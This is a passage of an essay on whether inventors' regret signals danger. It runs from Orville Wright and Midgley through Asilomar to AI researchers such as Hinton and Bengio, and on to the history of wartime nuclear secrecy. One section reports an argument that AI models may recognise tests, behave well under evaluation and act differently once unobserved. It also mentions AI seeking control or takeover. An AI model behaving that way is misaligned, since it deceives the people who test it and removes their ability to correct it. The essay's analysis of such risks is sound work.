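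Mytour's *10 inventions people wish they hadn't created* cites a 1943 interview with the St. Louis Post-Dispatch in which Orville was proud of the good that aircraft might do but bitter about their use for destruction. In his best-known statement on the subject, also from the war years, he said he had no regrets about his part in the invention, though nobody could deplore the destruction more than he did. He compared the aeroplane to fire, which does terrible damage but which he was glad somebody had learned to light. He felt outcome regret about the bombing, but the lists omit his explicit denial that he regretted his own part in the invention.

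Arthur Galston had a much looser connection to Agent Orange, which *6 Scientists Who Regret Their Greatest Inventions* lists as his invention. As a graduate student in the early 1940s, he studied a chemical that made soya beans flower sooner and found that too much of it made the leaves fall off. Military researchers took up this line of work, and in the 1960s American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a mixture of two other herbicides, over the forests and crops of Vietnam.

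Galston campaigned against the spraying from the mid-1960s, and so took some responsibility for a use of science that he had neither intended nor controlled. But in 2003, in a remark Kane quotes, he said that any discovery is morally neutral and that people can turn it to constructive or destructive ends, which is "not the fault of science". Kane is right to put him in the introduction rather than among the ten who apologised, because the remark defends research. His case shows that someone can work hard to stop a harmful use of science without disowning the science itself.

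Zuckerman's apology is genuine. In the 1990s he worked for a company that hosted people's web pages and made its money from advertising. Advertisers did not want to seem to endorse what was on the pages, so he wrote code that opened the advertisement in a separate window. In a 2014 essay in The Atlantic he said he was sorry and that "our intentions were good", accepting more blame for the pop-up advertisement than Wright did for the bomber. The essay mainly attacked advertising as the default way to pay for the internet, and Listverse's *10 inventions that people really regretted inventing* (2019) notes that he suggested users pay for services in return for privacy.

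An inventor can also sincerely regret an invention and still be wrong about how much harm it does. Aza Raskin designed infinite scroll, which loads more of a web page whenever the reader nears the bottom, and has since campaigned against addictive technology. Shaked repeats Raskin's calculation that the feature wastes 200,000 human lifetimes every day. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is 16 million years a day, or more than 17 hours a day for each of the world's eight billion people. The figure cannot be right, though infinite scroll may still waste a great deal of time.

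### Harm without regret, and regret for caution

Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which led to fertilisers that now help feed much of the world. He also led Germany's development of poison gas during the First World War and supervised the first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915. He later defended gas as no crueller than other weapons. He is not known to have expressed regret for it, and neither specimen includes him.

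Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, introduced leaded petrol in the 1920s and then Freon, a coolant for refrigerators. The lead poisoned people for decades, and Freon belongs to a family of gases that damage the ozone layer. Shaked cites the historian J. R. McNeill's verdict that Midgley harmed the atmosphere more than any other single organism, but says Midgley could never have foreseen this. That is fair for Freon, because scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer only in 1974, thirty years after his death, but much less fair for lead. In 1924 workers died while making the additive, and Midgley, who had suffered from lead poisoning himself, washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

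Midgley is not known to have regretted either invention. Van Hooijdonk's article *Innovators who came to regret their creations* includes him, but that is not evidence that he regretted anything. The article reports that the world stopped using leaded petrol in July 2021.

Scientists can also regret having been too careful. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease, and asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

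By the late 1970s Watson had turned against the rules and was saying publicly that he regretted signing the letter and that the dangers were imaginary. Researchers have since made a great many recombinant organisms without any known epidemic. That supports Watson, though the precautions may have helped, and the pause may have been sensible given what people knew in 1974. The same doubts apply to a physicist's regret about the bomb. Anyone who treats Oppenheimer's regret as evidence that he should have held back should also treat Watson's as evidence that the signatories were wrong to pause their work.

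Watson does not fit easily into lists of regretted inventions, because he regretted a warning he had given. The closest view to his in Shaked comes from the chemist Yonatan Dubi, who calls regret about technology "a rather romantic notion" and says that people should regret having held back research into nuclear energy. Unlike Watson, however, Dubi was regretting other people's caution.

### The cases the lists leave out

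A selection effect is a distortion that arises when cases are chosen for the very feature being studied. The people who compiled these lists looked for regret and found it, or something close to it. To learn whether regret is a sign of danger, we also need the inventors who expressed none. The table sorts some inventors by whether they voiced regret and whether their invention did grave harm, meaning that it contributed to a great many deaths or to lasting damage on a similar scale, whatever good it also did.

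| | Grave harm | No grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret voiced** | Kalashnikov, on a generous reading of his letter | Zuckerman, Sylvan, Conron |
| **No known regret** | Haber, Midgley, Orville Wright, probably Nobel | Almost every other inventor |

The lists are meant to cover only the top row, so they leave both cells of the bottom row empty. A list that includes Wright or Nobel puts someone from the bottom row in the top one. The bottom right cell is by far the largest. The United States alone has granted more than ten million patents, and hardly anyone has asked the inventors how they feel about their inventions.

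The lists therefore cannot show whether regret is more common among the makers of dangerous things. The top row does show that people can regret inventions in either column, which rules out the simplest version of the argument, that a maker's regret proves the invention is gravely harmful.

### How much regret could prove

Regret might still be some evidence of danger without being proof. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is how much more likely an inventor is to voice regret if the invention does grave harm than if it does not.

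The following figures are invented. Suppose that 5 per cent of inventions do grave harm, and that makers voice regret in 60 per cent of the harmful cases and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 inventions, 50 are then harmful and 950 harmless. Makers regret 30 of the harmful inventions and 285 of the harmless ones, or 315 altogether. The probability that a regretted invention is harmful is

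(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.030 / 0.315 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2, so regret doubles the odds of grave harm from 1:19 to 2:19. The probability also nearly doubles, but more than nine in ten of the regretted inventions are still harmless, because harmless inventions far outnumber harmful ones. A lack of regret is mildly reassuring, as only 20 of the 685 inventions that nobody regretted, or 2.9 per cent, are harmful.

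Other figures give very different results. If makers of harmless things voiced regret in only 3 per cent of cases, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the probability of harm would rise to about 51 per cent. The ratio could even be below 1, since people whose inventions have killed thousands have the strongest motive for denial. If those people voiced regret in 10 per cent of cases and makers of harmless things did so in 30 per cent, regret would lower the probability of grave harm to 1.7 per cent. The result also depends on the starting figure. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who already had good reason to put the risk at 50 per cent would raise it to 67 per cent.

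We cannot learn from the lists which of these figures is closest to the truth. To work out how often the makers of harmful things voice regret, we need to count those who don't, and the same goes for harmless things. The share of regretted inventions on a list that did grave harm is no substitute, because it depends on which examples the compilers chose. In Kane's ten, only the AK-47 did grave harm, which gives 10 per cent and happens to be very close to the invented example. But Kane deliberately chose "recent or less known examples" and left Einstein and Nobel for the introduction. loveMONEY had no such rule, and four of its 18 creations (the atomic bomb appears twice), or 22 per cent, did grave harm if we count the aeroplane, dynamite, the bomb and the AK-47.

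Adding more famous inventors would not solve the problem, because the record is uneven. Reporters asked Orville Wright and Kalashnikov about the deaths their inventions had caused, but nobody asks the inventor of a better hinge about regret. Makers of deadly things therefore get more chances to voice it, which would make the likelihood ratio look higher than it is. Early deaths would make it look lower. Wilbur Wright did not live to see the bombers, nor Midgley the damage to the ozone layer, so we can't infer from their silence what they would have felt.

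A better study would choose its inventions without knowing how their makers felt, for instance at random from patent records or an encyclopaedia of technology. One group of researchers would judge how much harm each invention did without seeing anything the makers had said. Another group would look for regret in the same kinds of sources for every maker, spend the same effort on each, and record exactly what the maker regretted. Makers who died before the harm became known would need separate treatment.

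Because grave harm is rare, a random sample of 200 inventions would contain only about ten harmful ones at the hypothetical rate of 5 per cent. Researchers could instead take 100 harmful and 100 harmless inventions. This would not distort the likelihood ratio as long as they chose the cases by harm and not by regret, but they would need other evidence to estimate how common grave harm is. If they found regret in 60 of the harmful cases and 30 of the harmless ones, the ratio would again be 2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.8.

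They would also have to date every statement. Kalashnikov wrote to the patriarch more than sixty years after he designed the rifle, and Zuckerman apologised after pop-up advertisements had annoyed people for well over a decade. By then everyone could see the harm, and the inventor's regret added little to what people knew about it. For a technology whose worst effects still lie in the future, the useful cases are those in which makers spoke before the harm was clear. These are harder to find, and they do not all support the same conclusion. Sobrero feared nitroglycerin before it came into commercial use, and it went on to kill many people. Berg and his colleagues worried at a similarly early stage that recombinant DNA could cause epidemics, which have not happened.

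## What AI researchers have said about their own work

People who worked on early computing and automatic control began to give warnings of their own soon after Hiroshima.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent part of the Second World War working out how to aim anti-aircraft guns by predicting where an aeroplane would be when the shell arrived. The same mathematics was useful for guided missiles. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for one of his wartime reports. Wiener refused in a letter, which The Atlantic Monthly published in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving people scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and that he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of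 irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the company could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was only a protest.

In the letter, Wiener wrote about what he would do next and did not say that he regretted his wartime research. He later warned about machines as well as governments. In a 1960 article in Science, he argued that if people cannot interfere in time with a machine they have started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem.

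Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, came closer to regret. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in a typed sentence and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, so a user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked about her unhappiness. The program understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients.

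These reactions disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He argued that people should never give a computer certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if it could do them. His complaint was mainly about other people's enthusiasm for ELIZA. He was more critical of himself over an earlier project, a computer system for a bank. He told MIT's student newspaper in 1985 that he had enjoyed the technical problems so much that he never thought about the social side effects.

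In the 1980s, computer scientists in Silicon Valley founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and warned of the risks of using AI in war. Communications of the ACM places Hinton and Bengio in the same tradition.

### Hinton from 2023 to 2026

The belief that Hinton regrets his life's work comes from Metz's article of 1 May 2023, which reported, in Metz's paraphrase, that a part of him now did. Hinton's quoted words were more guarded. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He presumably felt bad about something, but he did not say what. On the same day Fortune (2023) left out the qualification and wrote that he regretted the work. Hinton did correct another impression, that he had left Google to criticise it. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he tweeted that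 he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly.

Later interviewers asked Hinton directly whether he had regrets. "I don't really have regrets," he said at 75 in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He explained that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, while the risks had looked distant and uncertain. He said the decision to work on AI might have turned out to be unfortunate, "but it was a wise decision at the time".

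Joshua Rothman, who spent four days with Hinton for a New Yorker profile published that November, reached the same conclusion. "He doesn't regret what he did," Rothman said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio programme about the profile. In the programme, Rothman asked Hinton why people should not just stop developing AI. Hinton answered that it was "not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this", as we might have been without fossil fuels, but that competition between countries made stopping impossible.

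By 2023, Hinton had changed his estimate of how soon machines would match people. He had once thought it might take a hundred years, which seemed to leave plenty of time to deal with any danger. According to the profile, which Scanlan reprints with Rothman's comments, Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s and was pleased that the film's murderous computer was a neural network, because somebody was taking the technology seriously. Then ChatGPT explained a joke he had made up, a pun on "oxymoron" at the expense of Fox News. He had also come to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different data and then share what they have learned by adjusting their connections in the same way, while people have to explain things to one another slowly.

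Geoffrey Hinton gave his clearest statement on regret in October 2024, when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. In Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), he distinguishes two kinds, guilt over having done "something you knew you shouldn't have done" and regret over something "you would do again in the same circumstance" but that may not turn out well. "That second kind of regret I have," he said, because systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024) includes a sentence that Physics World leaves out: "In the same circumstances, I'd do the same again."

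Hinton's second kind of regret is a mild form of agent-regret, about harm that has not yet happened. He defines guilt as doing what you *knew* was wrong, so neither kind covers people who did not know but should have thought about it, such as a driver who never has his brakes checked.

Two months later, an interviewer asked Hinton what he could have done differently in his career. "I would like to have been concerned about this existential threat sooner," he replied, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He pointed out that Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, had already implied in the early 1950s that machines would get the better of us once they were cleverer than we are. The next day he told reporters that he had no guilty regret and would do the same again, but "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier", according to CKPG Today's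 *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). Like Feynman, who blamed himself for not thinking when Germany surrendered, Hinton regretted failing to consider something he could have considered at the time. He did not go as far as Feynman, who had called his own failure immoral.

Much of what Hinton said that autumn warned about AI without expressing regret. In *Banquet speech*, he told the Nobel guests that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a telephone interview recorded the day the prize was announced, he said he wished he had a simple recipe for safety but had none. He thought the biologists at Asilomar had set a good example, but that AI researchers would find it much harder to agree on limits because AI has many more practical uses than cloning.

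Hinton's latest remarks date from November 2026. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes an interview with The Guardian in which he said "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". The headline leaves out "it might be". He had said almost the same on the radio three years earlier. The remark is a judgement about how things may turn out rather than about his own conduct. He blamed other people much more freely, saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and would "rather have the money". He wanted companies to prove to an independent authority that a model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug companies must.

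Hinton's statements have been fairly consistent, and most of the apparent changes come from journalists' reporting. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, grouped him with Oppenheimer, Einstein and Nobel, and repeated as fact the story that Nobel founded his prizes out of distress at his legacy. Two days before the article appeared, Hinton had said that he would do the same work again.

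### Bengio and Altman

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That May he told the BBC that he would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. "You could say I feel lost," he added, though he thought people had to keep discussing the problem. His regret was about his priorities, and he did not say that he should have left the field.

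Bengio has since been more critical of himself, saying that he should have seen the danger sooner. He had come across the arguments about catastrophic risk years earlier but had not taken them very seriously. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he looked for psychological reasons and suggested that researchers want to feel that their work is good for the world, which makes it painful to consider that it might not be. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI. Making amends in this way is typical of agent-regret, but a scientist with no regrets might also have founded LawZero because the problem needed solving.

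In a 2019 conversation that the New York Times published in 2023, Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. According to NDTV, someone at a lunch in New York in December 2025 asked him whether he felt like Oppenheimer. Altman replied that AI would "transform the trajectory of human history" and that he felt the weight of responsibility. He did not say that he regretted anything, and feeling responsible for his work does not imply regret.

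He came closer to regret in India in June 2023, when he said he lost the most sleep over the "hypothetical idea" that OpenAI had already done something really bad by launching ChatGPT. But this was a fear that he might one day have reason to regret the launch, and the company has since released a series of more capable models.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought they continued because they were in a race and had not really grasped what was at stake. His posts spread far beyond the industry, partly because OpenAI had recently disclosed the Hugging Face breach and other breaches were coming to light.

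Several people replied that they agreed with him. According to Nautilus, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a probability of about 50 per cent. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would give up his shares in the company "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

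Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher who had just quit, told an interviewer that nobody could oversee AI systems at the scale companies were training them. If the pace continued, he said, people would not notice problems in time to fix them.

The warnings soon spread to other companies. Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, reports two statements from 14 September. In one, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety since early 2025. He thought AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out, but he was optimistic that companies and governments could manage the danger if they ended their "manic race". He had joined BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that trains people to work on making AI beneficial.

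The other statement came from Daniel Selsam, who was still at OpenAI and had spent fifteen years helping to build the kind of system he was warning about. He argued that developers judge a model by watching what it does, but that models are getting better at recognising when somebody is testing them. A model might then behave well in every test and differently once it believed nobody could stop it. If so, researchers would learn almost nothing from further tests about the case that matters most. He also guessed that a powerful system built to manage huge engineering projects might industrialise the planet until people could no longer live on it, though he admitted that nobody could predict exactly what it would do.

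None of these people is reported to have said he regretted his own work. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal who used to work at Google DeepMind, came closest in wording when he wrote that he was "so SO sorry" to people who were just learning that AI could kill them. But he was sorry that they had to hear such news, as a doctor might be, and was not apologising for causing the danger. People can also resign without regretting their work. Chughtai, for example, went to DeepMind to make AI safer, and he could stand by that decision and still conclude that he would do more good elsewhere.

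### Regret or warning?

The table applies the four questions about a maker's regret to these statements. Where a speaker gave no clear answer, the entry is the most likely reading.

| Researcher | What did they regret? | Would they act otherwise, knowing only what they knew then? | Did they accept blame? | Was the harm done or feared? | Regret or warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Nothing in the 1947 letter | Does not arise | Responsibility for what he might disclose | Done by the bomb, feared from missiles | Warning |
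| Weizenbaum | Ignoring the effects of his work for a bank | Probably | Some | Done, and worse feared | Both |
| Hinton | That AI may turn out badly, and that he thought about safety so late | Not about the research, perhaps about safety | Very little | Mainly feared | Both |
| Bengio | Not putting safety first | Perhaps | Some | Mainly feared | Both |
| Altman | Nothing definite | No sign of it | Responsibility, but not blame | Feared | Warning |
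| Coxon, Benton, Chughtai | Nothing explicit | Does not arise | They mostly criticised the industry | Feared | Warning |
| Hubinger, Selsam | Nothing explicit | No sign of it | No | Feared | Warning |

Hinton and Bengio, the two pioneers in the table who express regret about AI, wish they had thought about safety sooner, but neither says he should not have done the research. The younger researchers had much less to regret, because they joined the industry when the arguments about danger were already familiar, and several of them joined to work on safety. Their statements therefore resemble the Franck Report, which objected while there was still time to act, more than the story of a scientist who sees too late what he has made.

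### Makers who reject the alarm

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, so he is as much a maker of AI as they are. He told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous", and in a 2024 Wall Street Journal interview he called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." He has never said he regrets his work, and on his view he has no reason to.

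LeCun thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a poor route to human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argues that people have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers need not build it into machines.

In answer to the second argument, Hinton says that an AI system could seek control without any such wish, because control is a useful subgoal for almost any task. LeCun replies that engineers can give a system objectives and guardrails that rule out harmful subgoals. They therefore disagree mostly about whether engineers can do this reliably for systems far more capable than today's. The breaches of 2026 are some evidence against LeCun's view, but he has long argued for a different design, and the breaches do not settle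 how a system built that way would behave.

Other leading figures object to a slowdown more than to the fears themselves. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed calls for a pause in September 2026 and said the technology needs more powerful systems to progress. Zuckerberg thought each company should set its own pace, since it would be liable for any harm its models caused. Liability is a weak safeguard against extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

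### How far does a maker's testimony count?

A pioneer of neural networks may be no better than anyone else at predicting how society will use them. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work involves much more than reading scans, and in 2025 he conceded to the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. His forecasts of technical progress have also been unreliable, but there he underestimated the pace. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

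Defenders of makers' testimony can answer that much of it is about the systems themselves. Hinton told his Nobel interviewer that scientists understand the technology far better than politicians or the public. When Benton says that developers cannot oversee their models, or Hubinger says that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, each is describing his own field. A researcher's statement that nobody has solved a problem is also easier to trust than a prediction, because a rival who had solved it would have good reason to say so. But the chance of human extinction also depends on how governments, armies and markets respond, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of those. The gap between Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent and Irving's of 50 shows how much these figures depend on personal judgement.

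A more cynical objection is that companies raise alarm about AI to advertise their products, or to invite regulation that small rivals cannot afford. LeCun and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made this kind of accusation in 2023. The launch of OpenAI's model Astra in September 2026 gave them some support. OpenAI told reporters that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems, and moments later its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed them to "the AGI era". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Investors were not put off, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion.

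Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is better evidence than his denial, since a marketer would deny it too. The objection also does not explain Hinton, who left Google before he raised the alarm and now accuses company leaders of preferring money to safety, or Wiener, who had nothing to sell in 1960. Even against chief executives, it shows only that they would have a motive to warn whether or not the danger was real. That makes their warnings little evidence either way, but it does not make them false. In *AI's existential crisis* (2026), Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter argue that if companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. That demand is reasonable whether or not the companies are sincere.

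Money and reputation affect the other speakers too. Hinton had made his money when Google bought his company, so by 2023 he was financially free to be candid, and his warnings have made him far more famous than his research had. Chughtai and Krueger now work for organisations whose purpose depends on AI being dangerous. Thomas said he would sacrifice his shares, but he had not faced that choice. On the other side, Nvidia makes its money from the chips that a pause would leave unsold, and LeCun has staked his scientific reputation on the claim that language models are the wrong approach.

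Everyone in this debate has interests, so it makes sense to give more weight to statements people made at some risk or loss to themselves. Coxon and Benton gave up jobs at one of the most valuable companies in the world. Selsam publicly criticised the direction of the field while OpenAI still employed him. These actions are good evidence that the speakers are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people make mistakes, and readers still have to judge their arguments on the merits. Selsam's argument about testing does not depend on his motives, because other researchers can check it by measuring how often models recognise a test and whether they behave differently when they do.

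The number of people giving warnings can also be misleading. Coxon, Benton, Hubinger and Thomas all worked for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded out of concern about safety and which attracts people who share that concern. They read the same internal research and talk to one another. Coxon, Hubinger and Chughtai used the same phrase, "earnestly believe", within a week. Four independent witnesses who each doubled the odds that a claim was true would together multiply the odds by sixteen, but four colleagues who all relied on the same evidence would only double them.

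Some of the researchers who agree worked for different companies, Selsam for OpenAI and Chughtai for Google DeepMind. Hinton and Bengio reached their views as senior academics before most of the others spoke. These views are therefore partly independent, but less so than the number of names suggests, because the field is small and researchers often change employers. Irving, for example, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the government institute.

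Researchers who are not worried also have little reason to announce it, so public statements overrepresent alarm, much as lists of regretful inventors overrepresent regret. A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone the same question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 per cent or more. Most of those contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Still, the result suggests that Hubinger's estimate, published three years later, was well within the range of opinion in his field in 2023, and that Irving's was much higher than most. Repeating the survey now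 would show whether the breaches of 2026 changed many minds outside the companies involved.

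## The argument that somebody else would have done it

Hinton's "normal excuse" is a short version of the replaceability argument, the claim that one's own part made little difference because somebody else would have done the work. As an excuse, it needs four premises:

1. Other people could have done the work.
2. They would have done it.
3. They would have done it about as soon, and no more safely.
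4. A person is answerable only for the difference they make.

If any of these is false, the excuse fails or weakens. For example, an inventor whose rivals were ten years behind is still responsible for what the invention did in those ten years.

People also use the argument as a justification, which is a stronger claim than an excuse. The refugee physicists of 1939, for example, thought their work would change a great deal, because it would be much better for America to have the bomb than for Germany alone to have it. The justification can hold even if the scientists were wrong about their rival, as long as the mistake was reasonable, whereas the excuse depends on what would really have happened.

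### Szilard's plan for secrecy

In 1939 Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing results that could lead to a bomb. He wanted the research to continue, but to be kept among laboratories outside the dictatorships. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one, and had proposed a similar agreement in 1935. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that British physicists correctly thought the chain reaction he had in mind at that time was unworkable.

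In January 1939, after the discovery of fission, nobody yet knew whether uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the finding secret if it did, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

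On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team announced in Nature that fission releases neutrons. The New York physicists had found the same thing independently, but had asked their journal to hold the papers back. Szilard and his friends then cabled Paris to propose that scientists submit papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit, and that journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate, and so did Bohr, despite his doubts. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now", and the New York papers came out in April.

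Joliot's team had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science, and he expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The team also relied on the replaceability argument. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press release had even led them to think that Americans had already announced their discovery. But Weart finds that when the French did their experiment, the only other group doing a similar one was the group in New York that was waiting for their answer.

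The Americans made a similar mistake. Szilard recalled that Rabi visited Illinois, found that a physicist there knew about the New York results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi's conclusion influenced the head of the physics department, who decided in favour of publication.

On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. Official research followed in both countries. Scientists in either country could soon have made the measurement themselves, so secrecy would probably have delayed this research by months rather than years.

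A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Szilard withheld one of his papers on nuclear reactors, and Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. In June two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without seeing its connection with the bomb. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that his committee review papers on fission before publication. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government help. Scientists were readier to agree because Germany was then overrunning France, but also because Breit's promise protected their credit and so left them with less to give up.

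It is hard to say how much this achieved. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that the German measurement was correct for German graphite, which was less pure than American graphite. Even so, the Germans might have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth making. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best.

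### What the Germans had attempted by 1942

Germany had excellent physicists, and they began work on uranium in 1939. By 1942 they had tried one method of separating uranium-235, abandoned it, and started on another that never got beyond experiments. Around May 1942, Werner Heisenberg and a colleague in Leipzig built a small assembly of uranium and heavy water that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, a few weeks before Fermi's team did the same with graphite. Neither assembly could sustain a chain reaction.

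The German scientists had done almost nothing on the bomb itself. An Army report of February 1942 praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but Popp and colleagues found no work on it in the technical chapters. Germany had no large cyclotron, the machine needed to make the first samples of plutonium. Nobody in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Birmingham in a few days in the spring of 1940. The whole uranium project cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. They conclude that it could not have built a uranium bomb during the war, and that a few plutonium bombs were just conceivable if an all-out effort had begun by about mid-1940.

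The historian Mark Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, disagrees and calls the German research a nuclear weapons programme. He considers American and German progress comparable until the summer of 1942, and thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject this account of the scientists' effort. But both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required. This matters for the replaceability argument because it means that Germany would not have built the bomb during the war if the Allies had not.

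The Allied scientists could not be sure of this at the time, though they had some clues. Peierls went through German physics journals and was reassured to see that well-known physicists were still publishing on other subjects. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have taken this as proof. Fear of a German bomb was therefore a reasonable justification for starting the Manhattan Project, even though the fear was largely mistaken. The justification was much weaker after 1944, when the Allies had better evidence.

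Heisenberg made a similar argument from the German side. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he had decided by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's wartime means, and probably its enemies' as well. Yet Walker recounts that in 1942 Heisenberg told political leaders that Germany had to continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same. He may have exaggerated, since the scientists needed official support to keep their funding and stay away from the front. The replaceability argument often has this problem, because people who want to continue their work have a motive to believe that their rivals are doing it too.

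### The Soviet test of 1949

The first Soviet test came only four years after Trinity, which is the best evidence that others could and would have built a bomb. But Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, which persuaded Stalin to spend heavily on one, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet scientists details of the American plutonium bomb. Britain, where Frisch and Peierls had first worked out the idea, did not test its own until 1952. Without the Manhattan Project, both countries would probably have taken longer.

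Others could therefore have built the bomb, and somebody almost certainly would have within a few decades. The claim that they would have built it about as soon is much harder to defend, because even single steps could depend on a few people. In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls described a bomb that used fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235. The main American committee did not discuss fast neutrons until July 1941, although American scientists had attended British meetings on the subject.

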